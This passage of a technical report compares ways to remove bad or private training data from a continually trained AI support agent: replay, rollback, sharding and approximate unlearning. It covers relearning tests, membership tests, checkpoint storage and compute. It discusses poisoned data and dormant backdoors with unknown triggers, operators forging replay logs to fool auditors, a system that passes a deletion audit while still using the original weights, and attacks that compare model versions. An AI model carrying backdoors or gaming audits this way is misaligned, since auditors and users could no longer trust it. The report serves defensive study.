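Bit-exact replay should make forging much harder, because the auditor no longer has to accept near matches. A forged batch that is off by 10⁻⁶ would fail. But X did not test forged logs, and he warns that hashes don't protect against a dishonest operator who controls both the files and the recorded hashes. To address this, the operator could send the hashes to an outside party after every update, before anyone knows which data is bad.

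Thudi and colleagues suggest verifiable computation, which lets an outsider confirm that a computer ran a given calculation on given data. An operator could still run the calculation on a forged batch, so the researchers would also restrict where the data can come from. X adds that a clean replay dataset doesn't show that the deleted data is gone from backups, caches or old checkpoints.

### Comparing the repaired agent with a control

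In a behavioral test, the refund agent's operator can first check for the original fault by repeating the late requests from the forget set. The operator can then try requests that were not used in the repair, with different wording, languages, dates and shops. In studies cited in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026), researchers recovered supposedly forgotten information by rephrasing or translating the question.

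A model can pass these tests with most of its network unchanged. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) tested image classifiers that had to forget whole classes of images. Retraining only the final layer on the remaining classes reduced accuracy on the forgotten ones to 0%, the same as retraining the full model. Accuracy on the remaining classes was similar, at 93.2% compared with 94.7% in one test.

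When the forget set contains individual examples instead of a whole class, 0% is usually the wrong target. A model can often get an example right without having trained on it, because it has learned from similar ones. *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (2024) gives these results for an image classifier:

| Model | Accuracy on the forget set | Membership score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 0.00 |
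| Retrained without the forget set | 73.6% | 0.65 |
| Trained further on retained data | 82.9% | 0.41 |
| SCRUB | 69.4% | 0.58 |
| SalUn | 51.1% | 0.97 |
| Random labels | 36.2% | 0.83 |

The last three rows are approximate unlearning methods. A higher membership score means that a test classified more of the forgotten examples as data the model had never seen. SalUn and random labels caused the most forgetting, but they went well beyond the retrained model's level. SCRUB came closest to the retrained model on average, but its accuracy varied widely between runs (69.4% ± 18.5).

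The control has to be smaller than a fully retrained model, because an operator who could retrain fully would deploy that model instead. One option is to start from a clean checkpoint and train an adapter on a sample of retained episodes. If the control wrongly grants 3% of late refund requests, the repaired agent should grant about 3% too. Training two or three controls with different seeds shows how much of any difference between the control and the repaired agent is due to chance.

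The control also has to match the agent's own training. X compared his Llama model with a published reference model that had never seen the 400 deleted examples but had a different training history. He measured the largest gap between the two models' cumulative score distributions, where 0 means they are identical. The gap was 0.2075 before the deletion and 0.2100 after it, so the model looked no closer to the reference even after exact removal. The difference in training history may have hidden any effect of the deletion, and the model may also have learned little from those examples.

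### Membership inference

Membership inference is a test for whether a model was trained on a particular example. A simple version checks whether the model assigns the example an unusually high probability, often compared with the probability from another model. Researchers usually report how often the test ranks a random training example above a random unseen one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

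Membership tests are most useful for private data, where the operator wants to remove all traces even if the agent behaves well. Passing one is only weak evidence that a fault is gone. Pawelczyk and colleagues found that most of the methods they tested passed a standard membership test while the poisoned data still affected the model.

A low score can also be a warning, because an attacker may notice that a model behaves oddly on certain text and conclude that someone asked to have that text removed. The repaired agent should therefore score about the same as the control, not as low as possible. In *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, Tiwary, Srivastava and A.P. (2026) tested whether eleven unlearning methods leak evidence of the removal. Four failed, three passed partly and four passed, but none of the four that passed preserved the model's other knowledge well enough.

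Tiwary and colleagues also propose a score that the operator can show to the person who requested the deletion. The score is the average per-token drop in an answer's log-probability from the original model to the unlearned one. If the drop is much larger for deleted data than for retained data, they call the deletion auditable. This is much weaker evidence than a record of the procedure, because a model can respond differently to the deleted data and still be influenced by it.

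Their own method trains the model until the log-probability of tokens in the deleted data has fallen by an average of 6, which makes a typical token about 400 times less likely if the logarithms are natural. The deployed system then drafts its answers with the original model and uses the unlearned one only to reject drafts. This may pass the audit and hide the deletion from outsiders, but the system still uses the weights that were trained on the deleted data.

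### Relearning

Relearning tests can help show whether the bad data's influence has been removed or only suppressed. The operator briefly fine-tunes a copy of the repaired model and checks whether the fault returns faster than it would appear in a model never trained on that data.

Suppose a model's output is *a* × *b*, where *a* stores the fault and *b* controls how strongly the model uses it. The faulty output is 2, which the contaminated model produces with *a* = 2 and *b* = 1. An unlearning method sets *b* to 0, so the output is 0. A clean control with *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0 also outputs 0. One training step towards the faulty output, with a learning rate of 0.25, raises *b* to 1 in the unlearned model, and its output returns to 2. In the control, the same step raises *b* to only 0.1 and the output to 0.02.

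Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, deliberately tried to restore unlearned data in Yi-6B, a language model with 6 billion parameters. They used six methods to unlearn a set of research abstracts and computer code, then trained each resulting model once on the whole set. Gradient ascent with a KL term had lowered accuracy on the set from 78.9% to between 66.2% and 71.0%, depending on the learning rate. After relearning, accuracy returned to about 77%. The models recovered more slowly when they were retrained on other data instead.

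These figures compare the relearned models with the original. A clean model would also improve after training on the forget set, so the figures don't show how much of the recovery came from information still in the weights. Even training on retained data can teach a clean model something about the forget set if the two datasets overlap, as *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) points out.

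*When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) deals with this by giving a retrained model the same fine-tuning. An agent's operator could measure

excess recovery = fault rate of the repaired agent after fine-tuning − fault rate of the control after the same fine-tuning

A clearly positive result suggests that the repair left some of the bad data's influence in place. A result near zero is reassuring only for the kind of fine-tuning the operator tried.

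### When ordinary updates bring the fault back

Relearning matters more for an agent than for a finished model, because the agent keeps training. If harmless tasks also use *b*, training on them can raise *b* and bring back the fault without any bad data.

Yoon and colleagues found this kind of return on TOFU, the benchmark about fictional authors. They made a 7-billion-parameter model forget ten of the authors, fine-tuned it on one of two harmless datasets, and then asked it for the forgotten authors' full names. One dataset had other questions about the forgotten authors. The other asked for the full names of different authors, in much the same format as the test questions.

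For all three unlearning methods tested, fine-tuning on questions in the same format restored more names than fine-tuning on questions about the same authors. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, the same-author questions restored no names, even with long fine-tuning, while the same-format questions restored names within a few updates. After SCRUB, the same-format questions restored all the names. A clean model could hardly have learned an invented name from questions about other people, so the names must still have been in the weights.

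Unlearning had mostly suppressed the standard wording of the answers ("The full name of the author is...") and affected the names less. Fine-tuning on data in the same format restored the wording, and the names came back with it. An agent's episodes tend to share a format, with the same tool calls and kinds of reply, so its ordinary updates may resemble the same-format dataset, the more dangerous of the two.

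*BLUR* (2025) found that relearning worked better when the data overlapped more with the forget set. But when Yoon and colleagues reran some of those tests with equal numbers of training steps and took the best result from each run, most of the advantage of related data disappeared. In one test, meaningless filler text worked about as well as related data.

Harmless training has also undone unlearning by accident. In *A mean teacher algorithm for unlearning of language models* (2025), researchers made a model forget some news articles, which seemed to weaken its ability to answer questions. They fine-tuned it on general instructions to repair this, and its knowledge of the articles also returned, even though the instructions were unlikely to contain them.

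Forgotten knowledge does not always return completely. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) reports that models fine-tuned on encyclopedia text stayed well below their original accuracy on the forgotten subjects. None of these studies tested an agent over many updates, so we do not know how often a fault would return in practice.

Rewording the forget set before unlearning may help. Yoon and colleagues had another model rewrite the forgotten questions in many forms. After 50 steps of gradient ascent on these versions, no names returned during later fine-tuning, and the unlearned model also kept more of its other knowledge. The refund agent's operator could reword the customers' messages in the same way, but the tool calls must keep their format.

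If the fault returns after an update, the operator should give the control the same update. If the control develops the fault too, the new batch probably contains bad or derived data. If only the repaired agent shows the fault, the repair probably suppressed it without removing it.

### An acceptance procedure

The refund agent's operator could use the following procedure before redeploying the agent:

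1. Choose the tests and pass marks before starting the repair. Keep some variants of the fault away from whoever chooses the unlearning settings, because those settings may otherwise fit the tests.
2. Check the record. For an exact method, confirm that the starting checkpoint is clean and that every later batch left out the forget set. For an approximate method, confirm that the forget set includes the derived data that carries the fault.
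3. Run the original fault and its variants on the contaminated agent, the repaired agent and the control. The contaminated agent should fail, or the tests can't detect the fault. The repaired agent should perform about as well as the control.
4. Test valid refunds and other ordinary tasks. Compare the results with those of the agent just before the repair, except on tasks where the fault had raised its score.
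5. If the data was private, run a membership test and look for scores that differ from the control's in either direction.
6. Fine-tune copies of the repaired agent and the control on several batches of ordinary, checked episodes, and repeat the fault tests after each batch. As a harder test, fine-tune fresh copies on half of the forget set and test them on the other half. Delete all the copies afterwards.
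7. Deploy the agent to a small share of customers first, and keep the fault tests in the checks that follow every update.

The strength of the evidence from a passed test depends on the number of attempts. If the agent handles all 300 late requests in a test correctly, the operator can be about 95% confident that it fails on fewer than 1% of such requests. With 10,000 late requests a month, a failure rate just under 1% would still mean almost 100 wrong refunds a month. The agent could fail more often on kinds of requests that the tests left out.

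Exact methods need the behavioral tests too. The record shows that the listed examples were left out of training, but the list may be incomplete, or the agent may have learned the same fault from derived data that looked harmless.

No test in this procedure can rule out a dormant backdoor with an unknown trigger. The agents that Boisvert and colleagues poisoned often did as well as clean ones on ordinary tasks, so step 3 would often miss the backdoor. Guessing the trigger is unlikely to work, even if it is short. A vocabulary of 50,000 words gives 2.5 billion two-word phrases, so a million different guesses would have a 0.04% chance of including the right one. The relearning tests may also miss the backdoor, since ordinary episodes need not contain the trigger.

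If the operator suspects a backdoor, it is safer to use an exact method to remove everything from the suspected source, including episodes that look harmless. This works only if the operator has identified the right source and starts from a checkpoint without the backdoor. Until the operator is confident of both, the agent should need a person's approval for any action that could cause serious harm if a hidden trigger set it off, such as issuing a large refund.

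## Storage, compute and lost learning compared on one case

In this invented case, a company runs a support agent with 8 billion weights. The agent handles 2,000 requests a day, and every night the company trains it once on that day's 2,000 episodes. On day 12, the agent wrongly waives a cancellation fee in 20 episodes, and a faulty check marks them as successes, so they enter training that night. The company notices the fault after night 30, when the agent has trained on 60,000 episodes. The 36,000 episodes from days 13 to 30 are derived data.

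### What the checkpoints take up

The weights alone take up 16 GB at the usual 16 bits (2 bytes) each. To continue training exactly, the company also needs a more precise 32-bit copy of the weights and Adam's two running averages, also stored in 32 bits. The total is 14 bytes per weight (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026, *TierCheck*), or 112 GB. In *LLMTailor*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured 112.47 GB for a full checkpoint of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

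| What the company saves | One checkpoint | 30 checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Weights only | 16 GB | 0.48 TB |
| Full training state | 112 GB | 3.36 TB |
| Full training state of a 40-million-weight adapter | 0.56 GB | 17 GB |

With an adapter, the company also needs one 16 GB copy of the frozen base model.

These amounts are affordable. At two cents per gigabyte a month, 30 full checkpoints cost about $67 a month to store. Research projects have kept more checkpoints; for example, *Lossless Compression for LLM Tensor Incremental Snapshots* (2025) lists 358 for a 6.74-billion-parameter model, at 13 GiB each, or about 5 TB in total. But an 8-billion-parameter agent updated every five hours would produce 196 TB of full checkpoints in a year, and a single full checkpoint of a trillion-parameter model takes 14 TB.

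A weights-only checkpoint is enough to serve customers but not to resume training smoothly. Sun and colleagues warn that training can resume with large spikes or noisy updates if the optimizer's averages are missing. The company could save the weights every night and the full state once a week, which would take 0.93 TB for the 30 nights.

Several methods make full checkpoints smaller, but each has a drawback for unlearning:

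- *BitSnap* (2025) compresses the model's weights by a factor of 16 and the optimizer's values by a factor of 2. It does this partly by rounding numbers, so a replay from such a checkpoint may not match the original run bit for bit.
- Sun and colleagues save some layers less often than others and later assemble a complete checkpoint from several partial ones. This reduced storage by a factor of 4.3 for the Llama model. After a contamination, every layer would have to come from before night 12.
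- Han and colleagues save a full checkpoint occasionally and only the changes in between. The company could use the saved changes to get from a full checkpoint after night 7 to the state after night 11 without retraining. It couldn't use the later changes, because they include the effect of the bad data.

Han and colleagues designed their system for crash recovery, where only the latest state matters. A company that uses such a system for unlearning has to change its rules for deleting old checkpoints.

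Replay also needs the training log and the episodes. At the rate in X's largest experiment, the log would take 12 MB for 60,000 episodes. If each episode has 10,000 tokens at about four bytes per token, their text takes 2.4 GB.

### Which checkpoints to keep

If the company keeps only the newest seven checkpoints, it has those from nights 24 to 30, and all contain the fault. *Edge Unlearning is Not "on Edge"!* (2024) describes this problem on small devices, where deleting the oldest checkpoints first means that removing old data requires retraining from the start. Haider, Nadeem and Rahman (2026), in *Physics-Aware Machine Unlearning for Cyber-Physical Systems*, note that operators often discover attacks on control systems weeks or months later. By then the clean checkpoint may have expired, or the attacker may have tampered with it.

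Suppose the company has room for five old checkpoints besides the base model and the current one. It could space them evenly, after nights 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25, or logarithmically, with each checkpoint twice as old as the next newer one. Logarithmic spacing would leave checkpoints that are 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 nights old, from nights 29, 28, 26, 22 and 14. The table shows how many nights the company would have to replay.

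| Bad data entered on | Checkpoint every night | Five, evenly spaced | Five, logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night 30 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Night 28 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Night 12 | 19 | 20 | 30 |
| Average over all 30 nights | 15.5 | 17.5 | 19.7 |

Even spacing never adds more than four nights to the replay. Logarithmic spacing can add many more, but the replay is always less than twice as long as with a checkpoint from every night. Logarithmic spacing works better if the company usually finds faults within a few days. In this case it works badly, because the oldest checkpoint dates from two nights after the bad data, so the company has to start again from the base model.

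Keeping the spacing even takes some planning because the company can't recreate a checkpoint it has deleted. *Online Checkpointing with Improved Worst-Case Guarantees* (Bringmann, Doerr and colleagues, 2013) describes a simple rule. If the company has room for five checkpoints, it saves one every night until the space is full. It then saves one every second night, each time deleting one from an odd-numbered night, until only even-numbered nights remain. It repeats this pattern with every fourth night, every eighth night and so on. After night 30, it would have checkpoints from nights 8, 12, 16, 20 and 24, and would need to replay 22 nights.

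Under this rule, the longest gap is at most about twice the gap that perfectly even spacing would give. Bringmann and colleagues found rules that keep it below 1.55 times the even gap for fewer than 60 checkpoints, and proved that no rule can get much below 1.3 times when there are many.

*Edge Unlearning is Not "on Edge"!* uses the Fibonacci sequence to choose which checkpoint to replace, so that some old ones survive. With room for eight checkpoints, it keeps numbers 3, 5, 6, 8, 9, 10, 12 and 14 of the first 14, while deleting the oldest first would leave 7 to 14. In one test, the Fibonacci method required retraining on 7% fewer examples than replacing checkpoints at random, so the exact rule may matter less than keeping a mix of ages.

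A practical compromise is to keep every checkpoint from the past week and one per week before that. After night 30, the company would have ten full checkpoints taking up 1.12 TB, and it could start the replay from night 7.

### The privacy cost of old checkpoints

Old checkpoints are a risk if the bad data is private. *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* (2025) studies an attacker who has access to a language model before and after exact removal. By comparing the two versions' predictions, the attacker extracted significantly more of the deleted text than from the old model alone. Deleting the old checkpoint doesn't fully solve this, since the attacker may have saved the old model's output while it was in service.

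The remaining customers may be exposed too. In *Dual-View Inference Attack* (2025), an attacker compared image classifiers from before and after unlearning to infer whether particular retained images had been in the training data.

*Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* (2026) assumes that compliance usually requires an operator to take the original model offline as soon as the unlearned one is ready. If the 20 episodes contained private data, the company should delete the checkpoints from nights 12 to 30 after testing the repaired agent. The checkpoints from the first 11 nights don't contain that data, so the company can keep them.

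Any retained checkpoint may contain information that a customer later asks the company to delete. If a customer's data first entered training on night 3, it has influenced 28 of the 30 nightly checkpoints. Deleting checkpoints after a set age reduces this risk but limits how far the company can roll back.

### What the repair takes to compute

The table measures each repair in nights of ordinary training. All 30 nights count as 30.

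| Remedy | Nights of training |
|---|---|
| Replay with nightly checkpoints | 19 |
| Replay with weekly checkpoints | 23 |
| Ten sharded adapters, one of them affected | 1.9 |
| Ten sharded adapters, bad episodes assigned at random | 16.7 |
| Approximate unlearning of the 20 episodes, one attempt | 0.2 |
| The same, trying 20 settings | 4 |
| Approximate unlearning of 1,820 episodes, one attempt | 18.2 |

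With nightly checkpoints, the company restores the one from night 11 and replays nights 12 to 30. Saving full checkpoints weekly instead uses 2.9 TB less storage and adds only four nights of replay, because the company has to go back to night 7.

Each of the ten sharded adapters trains on a tenth of every day's episodes. If all 20 bad episodes went to one adapter, replaying its 19 nights would take about 6% of the agent's total training. If the company assigned them at random, they would reach an average of 8.8 adapters. Replaying those would take about 56% of total training, compared with 63% for a single agent, so sharding would save little.

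The estimate for approximate unlearning assumes ten passes over the bad episodes and an equal number of good ones. One unlearning run takes very little computation, but the company would probably need to try several settings and test each result. If each test includes 300 attempts to trigger the fault and 300 ordinary tasks, testing 20 settings would take 12,000 task attempts, as many as the agent handles in six days. Replay usually needs only one such test.

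Derived data can remove approximate unlearning's advantage in computation. If 5% of the 36,000 later episodes also contain wrongly waived fees, the forget set grows from 20 episodes to 1,820. One unlearning attempt then takes nearly as much computation as the full replay.

By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six calculations per weight per token. At 10,000 tokens per episode, one night's training would take roughly 40 minutes on a GPU that sustains 400 trillion calculations per second. Replaying 19 nights would take about 13 hours on that GPU, or under two hours on eight if the work divides well. The company would have little reason to accept a less reliable repair to save that much computation. The savings would matter more with larger models, much longer episodes or reinforcement learning that needs new episodes.

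### How much good learning is lost

Plain rollback loses everything the agent learned on the last 19 nights. Leaving out the 20 bad episodes and replaying the other 37,980 from those nights can recover most of that learning.

This depends on keeping the derived data. If the company discards all 18 days of it, only the 1,980 good episodes from day 12 are left to replay. The repaired agent then recovers one night of learning and loses the other 18, which is barely better than plain rollback. Whether the company keeps the derived data therefore matters much more than whether the replay starts from night 11 or night 7.

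The company can compromise by filtering out the episodes with wrongly waived fees and training a small trial adapter on the rest. If the adapter still waives fees wrongly, the restored agent can redo some of the tasks.

Sharding reduces performance even if no bad data ever arrives. The table compares scores after ordinary and sharded training. S3T trains a different group of layers on each slice.

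| Method | Test | Ordinary training | Sharded training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 shards | Photos of objects | 71.6% | 60.7% |
| 16 shards | Photos of house numbers | 89.0% | 76.4% |
| S3T, Llama 2 7B | Truthful answers | 46.3% | 43.0% |
| S3T, Llama 3 8B | Truthful answers | 46.6% | 48.5% |

The photo results come from *Edge Unlearning is Not "on Edge"!* and the S3T results from Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues. These results suggest that the loss for an agent depends heavily on how much each component can rely on a strong base model, but they aren't enough to predict that loss.

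A small permanent rise in the failure rate can cause more failures over a year than a larger temporary one. Suppose sharding makes the support agent fail on an extra 2% of its requests, which adds 14,600 failures a year. Suppose a plain rollback makes it fail on an extra 3% at first, and this gap closes steadily over 19 days. The rollback then adds about 570 failures. On these invented figures, the company would need about 26 such rollbacks a year before sharding became the better choice.

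Approximate unlearning does not discard any particular night's training, but it can damage skills learned on any night, as gradient ascent did in the RESTOR tests on false facts. *Dual-View Inference Attack* also found that approximate methods affected a classifier's performance on retained data more than retraining did. The company can measure such damage only on the skills it thinks to test, whereas it knows exactly which episodes a rollback removed.

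### Rollback and gradient ascent in a direct test

Haider and colleagues compared rollback with gradient ascent on the same contaminated models. They trained two small neural networks on a simulated power grid, one to control charging stations for electric cars and the other to control solar panels.

The attacker replaced the correct outputs in the training data for 50 epochs, from epoch 900 to epoch 949. The false examples taught the charging controller to draw maximum power whatever the conditions. The developers then deployed the models immediately. Haider and colleagues tested five repairs:

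- Rollback restored the checkpoint from before the attack and replayed the 50 epochs with clean data.
- Plain gradient ascent took 300 steps away from the false outputs, then trained on clean data for 1,500 epochs.
- Physics-guided gradient ascent did the same, with an added penalty for outputs that break physical limits, such as charging with more power than is available.
- SISA retrained one of four components from before the attack, then averaged the weights of all four.
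- Full retraining started again and ran for 3,000 epochs.

The table shows how often the models' outputs broke a physical limit, averaged over both controllers, and the average power the charging stations drew in a simulated day.

| Model | Outputs breaking a limit | Charging power |
|---|---|---|
| Never poisoned | 0.8% | 27.0 kW |
| Poisoned | 34.2% | 500.0 kW |
| After rollback and replay | 2.8% | 27.0 kW |
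| After plain gradient ascent | 18.7% | 115.3 kW |
| After physics-guided ascent | 1.4% | 27.0 kW |
| After SISA | 3.9% | 27.0 kW |
| After full retraining | 0.9% | 27.0 kW |

Rollback worked far better than plain gradient ascent. It was also the fastest of the three repairs with published times for the charging controller, taking 2 seconds, compared with 38 for physics-guided ascent and 39 for SISA. Plain gradient ascent passed the usual checks for unlearning, because the model no longer reproduced the false outputs and its error on clean data was low. But the controller still drew more than four times the normal power, and the grid's voltage stayed too low all day.

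The comparison was slightly uneven because plain gradient ascent was the only repair that left out the original training's penalty for breaking physical limits. This explains part of its poor result. With the penalty, gradient ascent broke fewer limits than rollback did, possibly because it trained for 1,500 more epochs, while the rollback model stopped at epoch 949.

Some of the paper's figures are also hard to reconcile. The unpoisoned models broke limits in only 0.8% of outputs overall, but in a separate breakdown the unpoisoned charging controller broke one limit in 25.4%. Plain gradient ascent did worst of the five repairs on both measures, whether for that controller or for the two controllers together, so its ranking is more reliable than the exact percentages.

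Each network had only about 275,000 weights, and the support agent has roughly 29,000 times as many. The attack ended just before deployment, so the replay was short and there was no later learning to lose. Neither controller trained on data it had collected itself, so there was no derived data. These are nearly ideal conditions for rollback. The result supports using rollback soon after a burst of bad data, but it is little evidence of how well rollback would work on a fault that has gone unnoticed for 18 days.

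### Serving an old checkpoint during the repair

The company can put the checkpoint from night 11 back into service while it prepares the replay. This needs only the 16 GB of weights, so it works even if the company saved full training states less often than weights. If the company has also cleaned the agent's memory, the restored agent's new episodes are free of the fault and can go into later training.

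Whether this is better than keeping the current agent depends on what each one gets wrong. Suppose the old version fails on 100 more requests a day, while the current one wrongly waives 20 cancellation fees. The old version may be preferable if most of the 100 failures are just handoffs to a human, but probably not if they are wrong answers about medical equipment.

The company should also check what has changed since night 11. If it introduced new fee rules on day 20, the restored agent may still apply the old ones. Haider and colleagues raise a similar concern about restoring a controller after the layout of its power grid has changed. Updating the agent's instructions may be enough for a simple rule change.

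Another option is to keep the current agent in service but require a person to approve every waived fee. This suits a narrow fault that the software can recognise, but not private data that the agent might repeat in any conversation or a backdoor whose effects are unknown.

The interim solution can keep getting worse if the company keeps postponing the repair. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues note that performance falls as deletions accumulate, because each one may force the operator back to an earlier checkpoint. In their image tests with five shards of four slices each, SISA without retraining had no working model left after about 40 deletions.

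### When each remedy is the best choice

Replay is the best choice in the original case because it removes the 20 bad episodes exactly, takes about 13 GPU-hours and can keep most of the later learning if the remaining derived data passes the trial. The alternatives are better under other conditions.

If the bad episodes enter in a late burst on night 29, the company restores the checkpoint from night 28 and replays two nights. It can discard all 2,000 derived episodes from day 30 without losing much. Even rollback without replay loses only two nights of learning. Approximate unlearning helps little here because recently learned data tends to be the slowest to unlearn.

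If the 20 bad episodes are spread at random over the month, the company must repeat about 95% of the training on average. Sharding helps more here than in the original case. Each of ten adapters has about two bad episodes and restarts from just before the first one, so the company repeats about 58% of all training. For a company without shards, retraining from the base model takes only about 20 GPU-hours, so it is still the safest repair.

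If the errors are honest mistakes and the company doesn't have to remove their influence completely, it could instead add corrected versions of the episodes to the next few updates. This is quicker, but the company would have to test whether the old behavior is gone.

**Partly known poison.** Suppose an attacker planted all 20 episodes and the company has found only ten. Replay and sharded retraining would train on the other ten again. If the log shows that the ten known episodes came from one website, the company can remove every episode that used that site. Removing even 150 episodes would discard only 0.25% of the data. Replay would then have to start from a checkpoint saved before the first of those episodes.

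If the company can't identify the source, a method that weakens the weights behind a shared trigger might disable the hidden poison too. The evidence for this comes from image classifiers, so the company should still restrict what the agent can do without approval.

If the company kept only the last seven checkpoints, it has none from before the bad episodes, but it still has the base model, which was not trained on them. If it also kept each night's episodes, it can replay all 30 nights instead of 19, which takes about seven more GPU-hours.

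The problem is much harder if the company also deletes episodes after 14 days, because it then has only the episodes from days 17 to 30, all of them derived data. Approximate unlearning is then the only way to keep what the agent learned earlier. The company could use the base model to calculate a forget vector, but it would also need examples of the fault. Haider and colleagues report that their physics-guided method still worked with reconstructed examples of the poison, which raised the rate of broken limits by less than 2 percentage points. Mu and Klabjan's method of working backwards to an earlier checkpoint wouldn't help, because it needs the deleted episodes.

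If a customer asks the company every week to delete an episode, a single agent must repeat, on average, about half its training each time. If the agent serves many separate businesses, giving each its own adapter limits the work to one business's data. Sharding suits this situation best, especially if the businesses have different rules and would gain little from sharing what the agent learns.

For a very large model with a long fine-tuning history, approximate unlearning becomes more attractive when replay would take thousands of GPU-hours and the fault is narrow and easy to test. The forget set must also stay small after the company adds the derived data that carries the fault. If the company has to prove that it removed someone's private data, it still needs an exact method, however long the replay takes.
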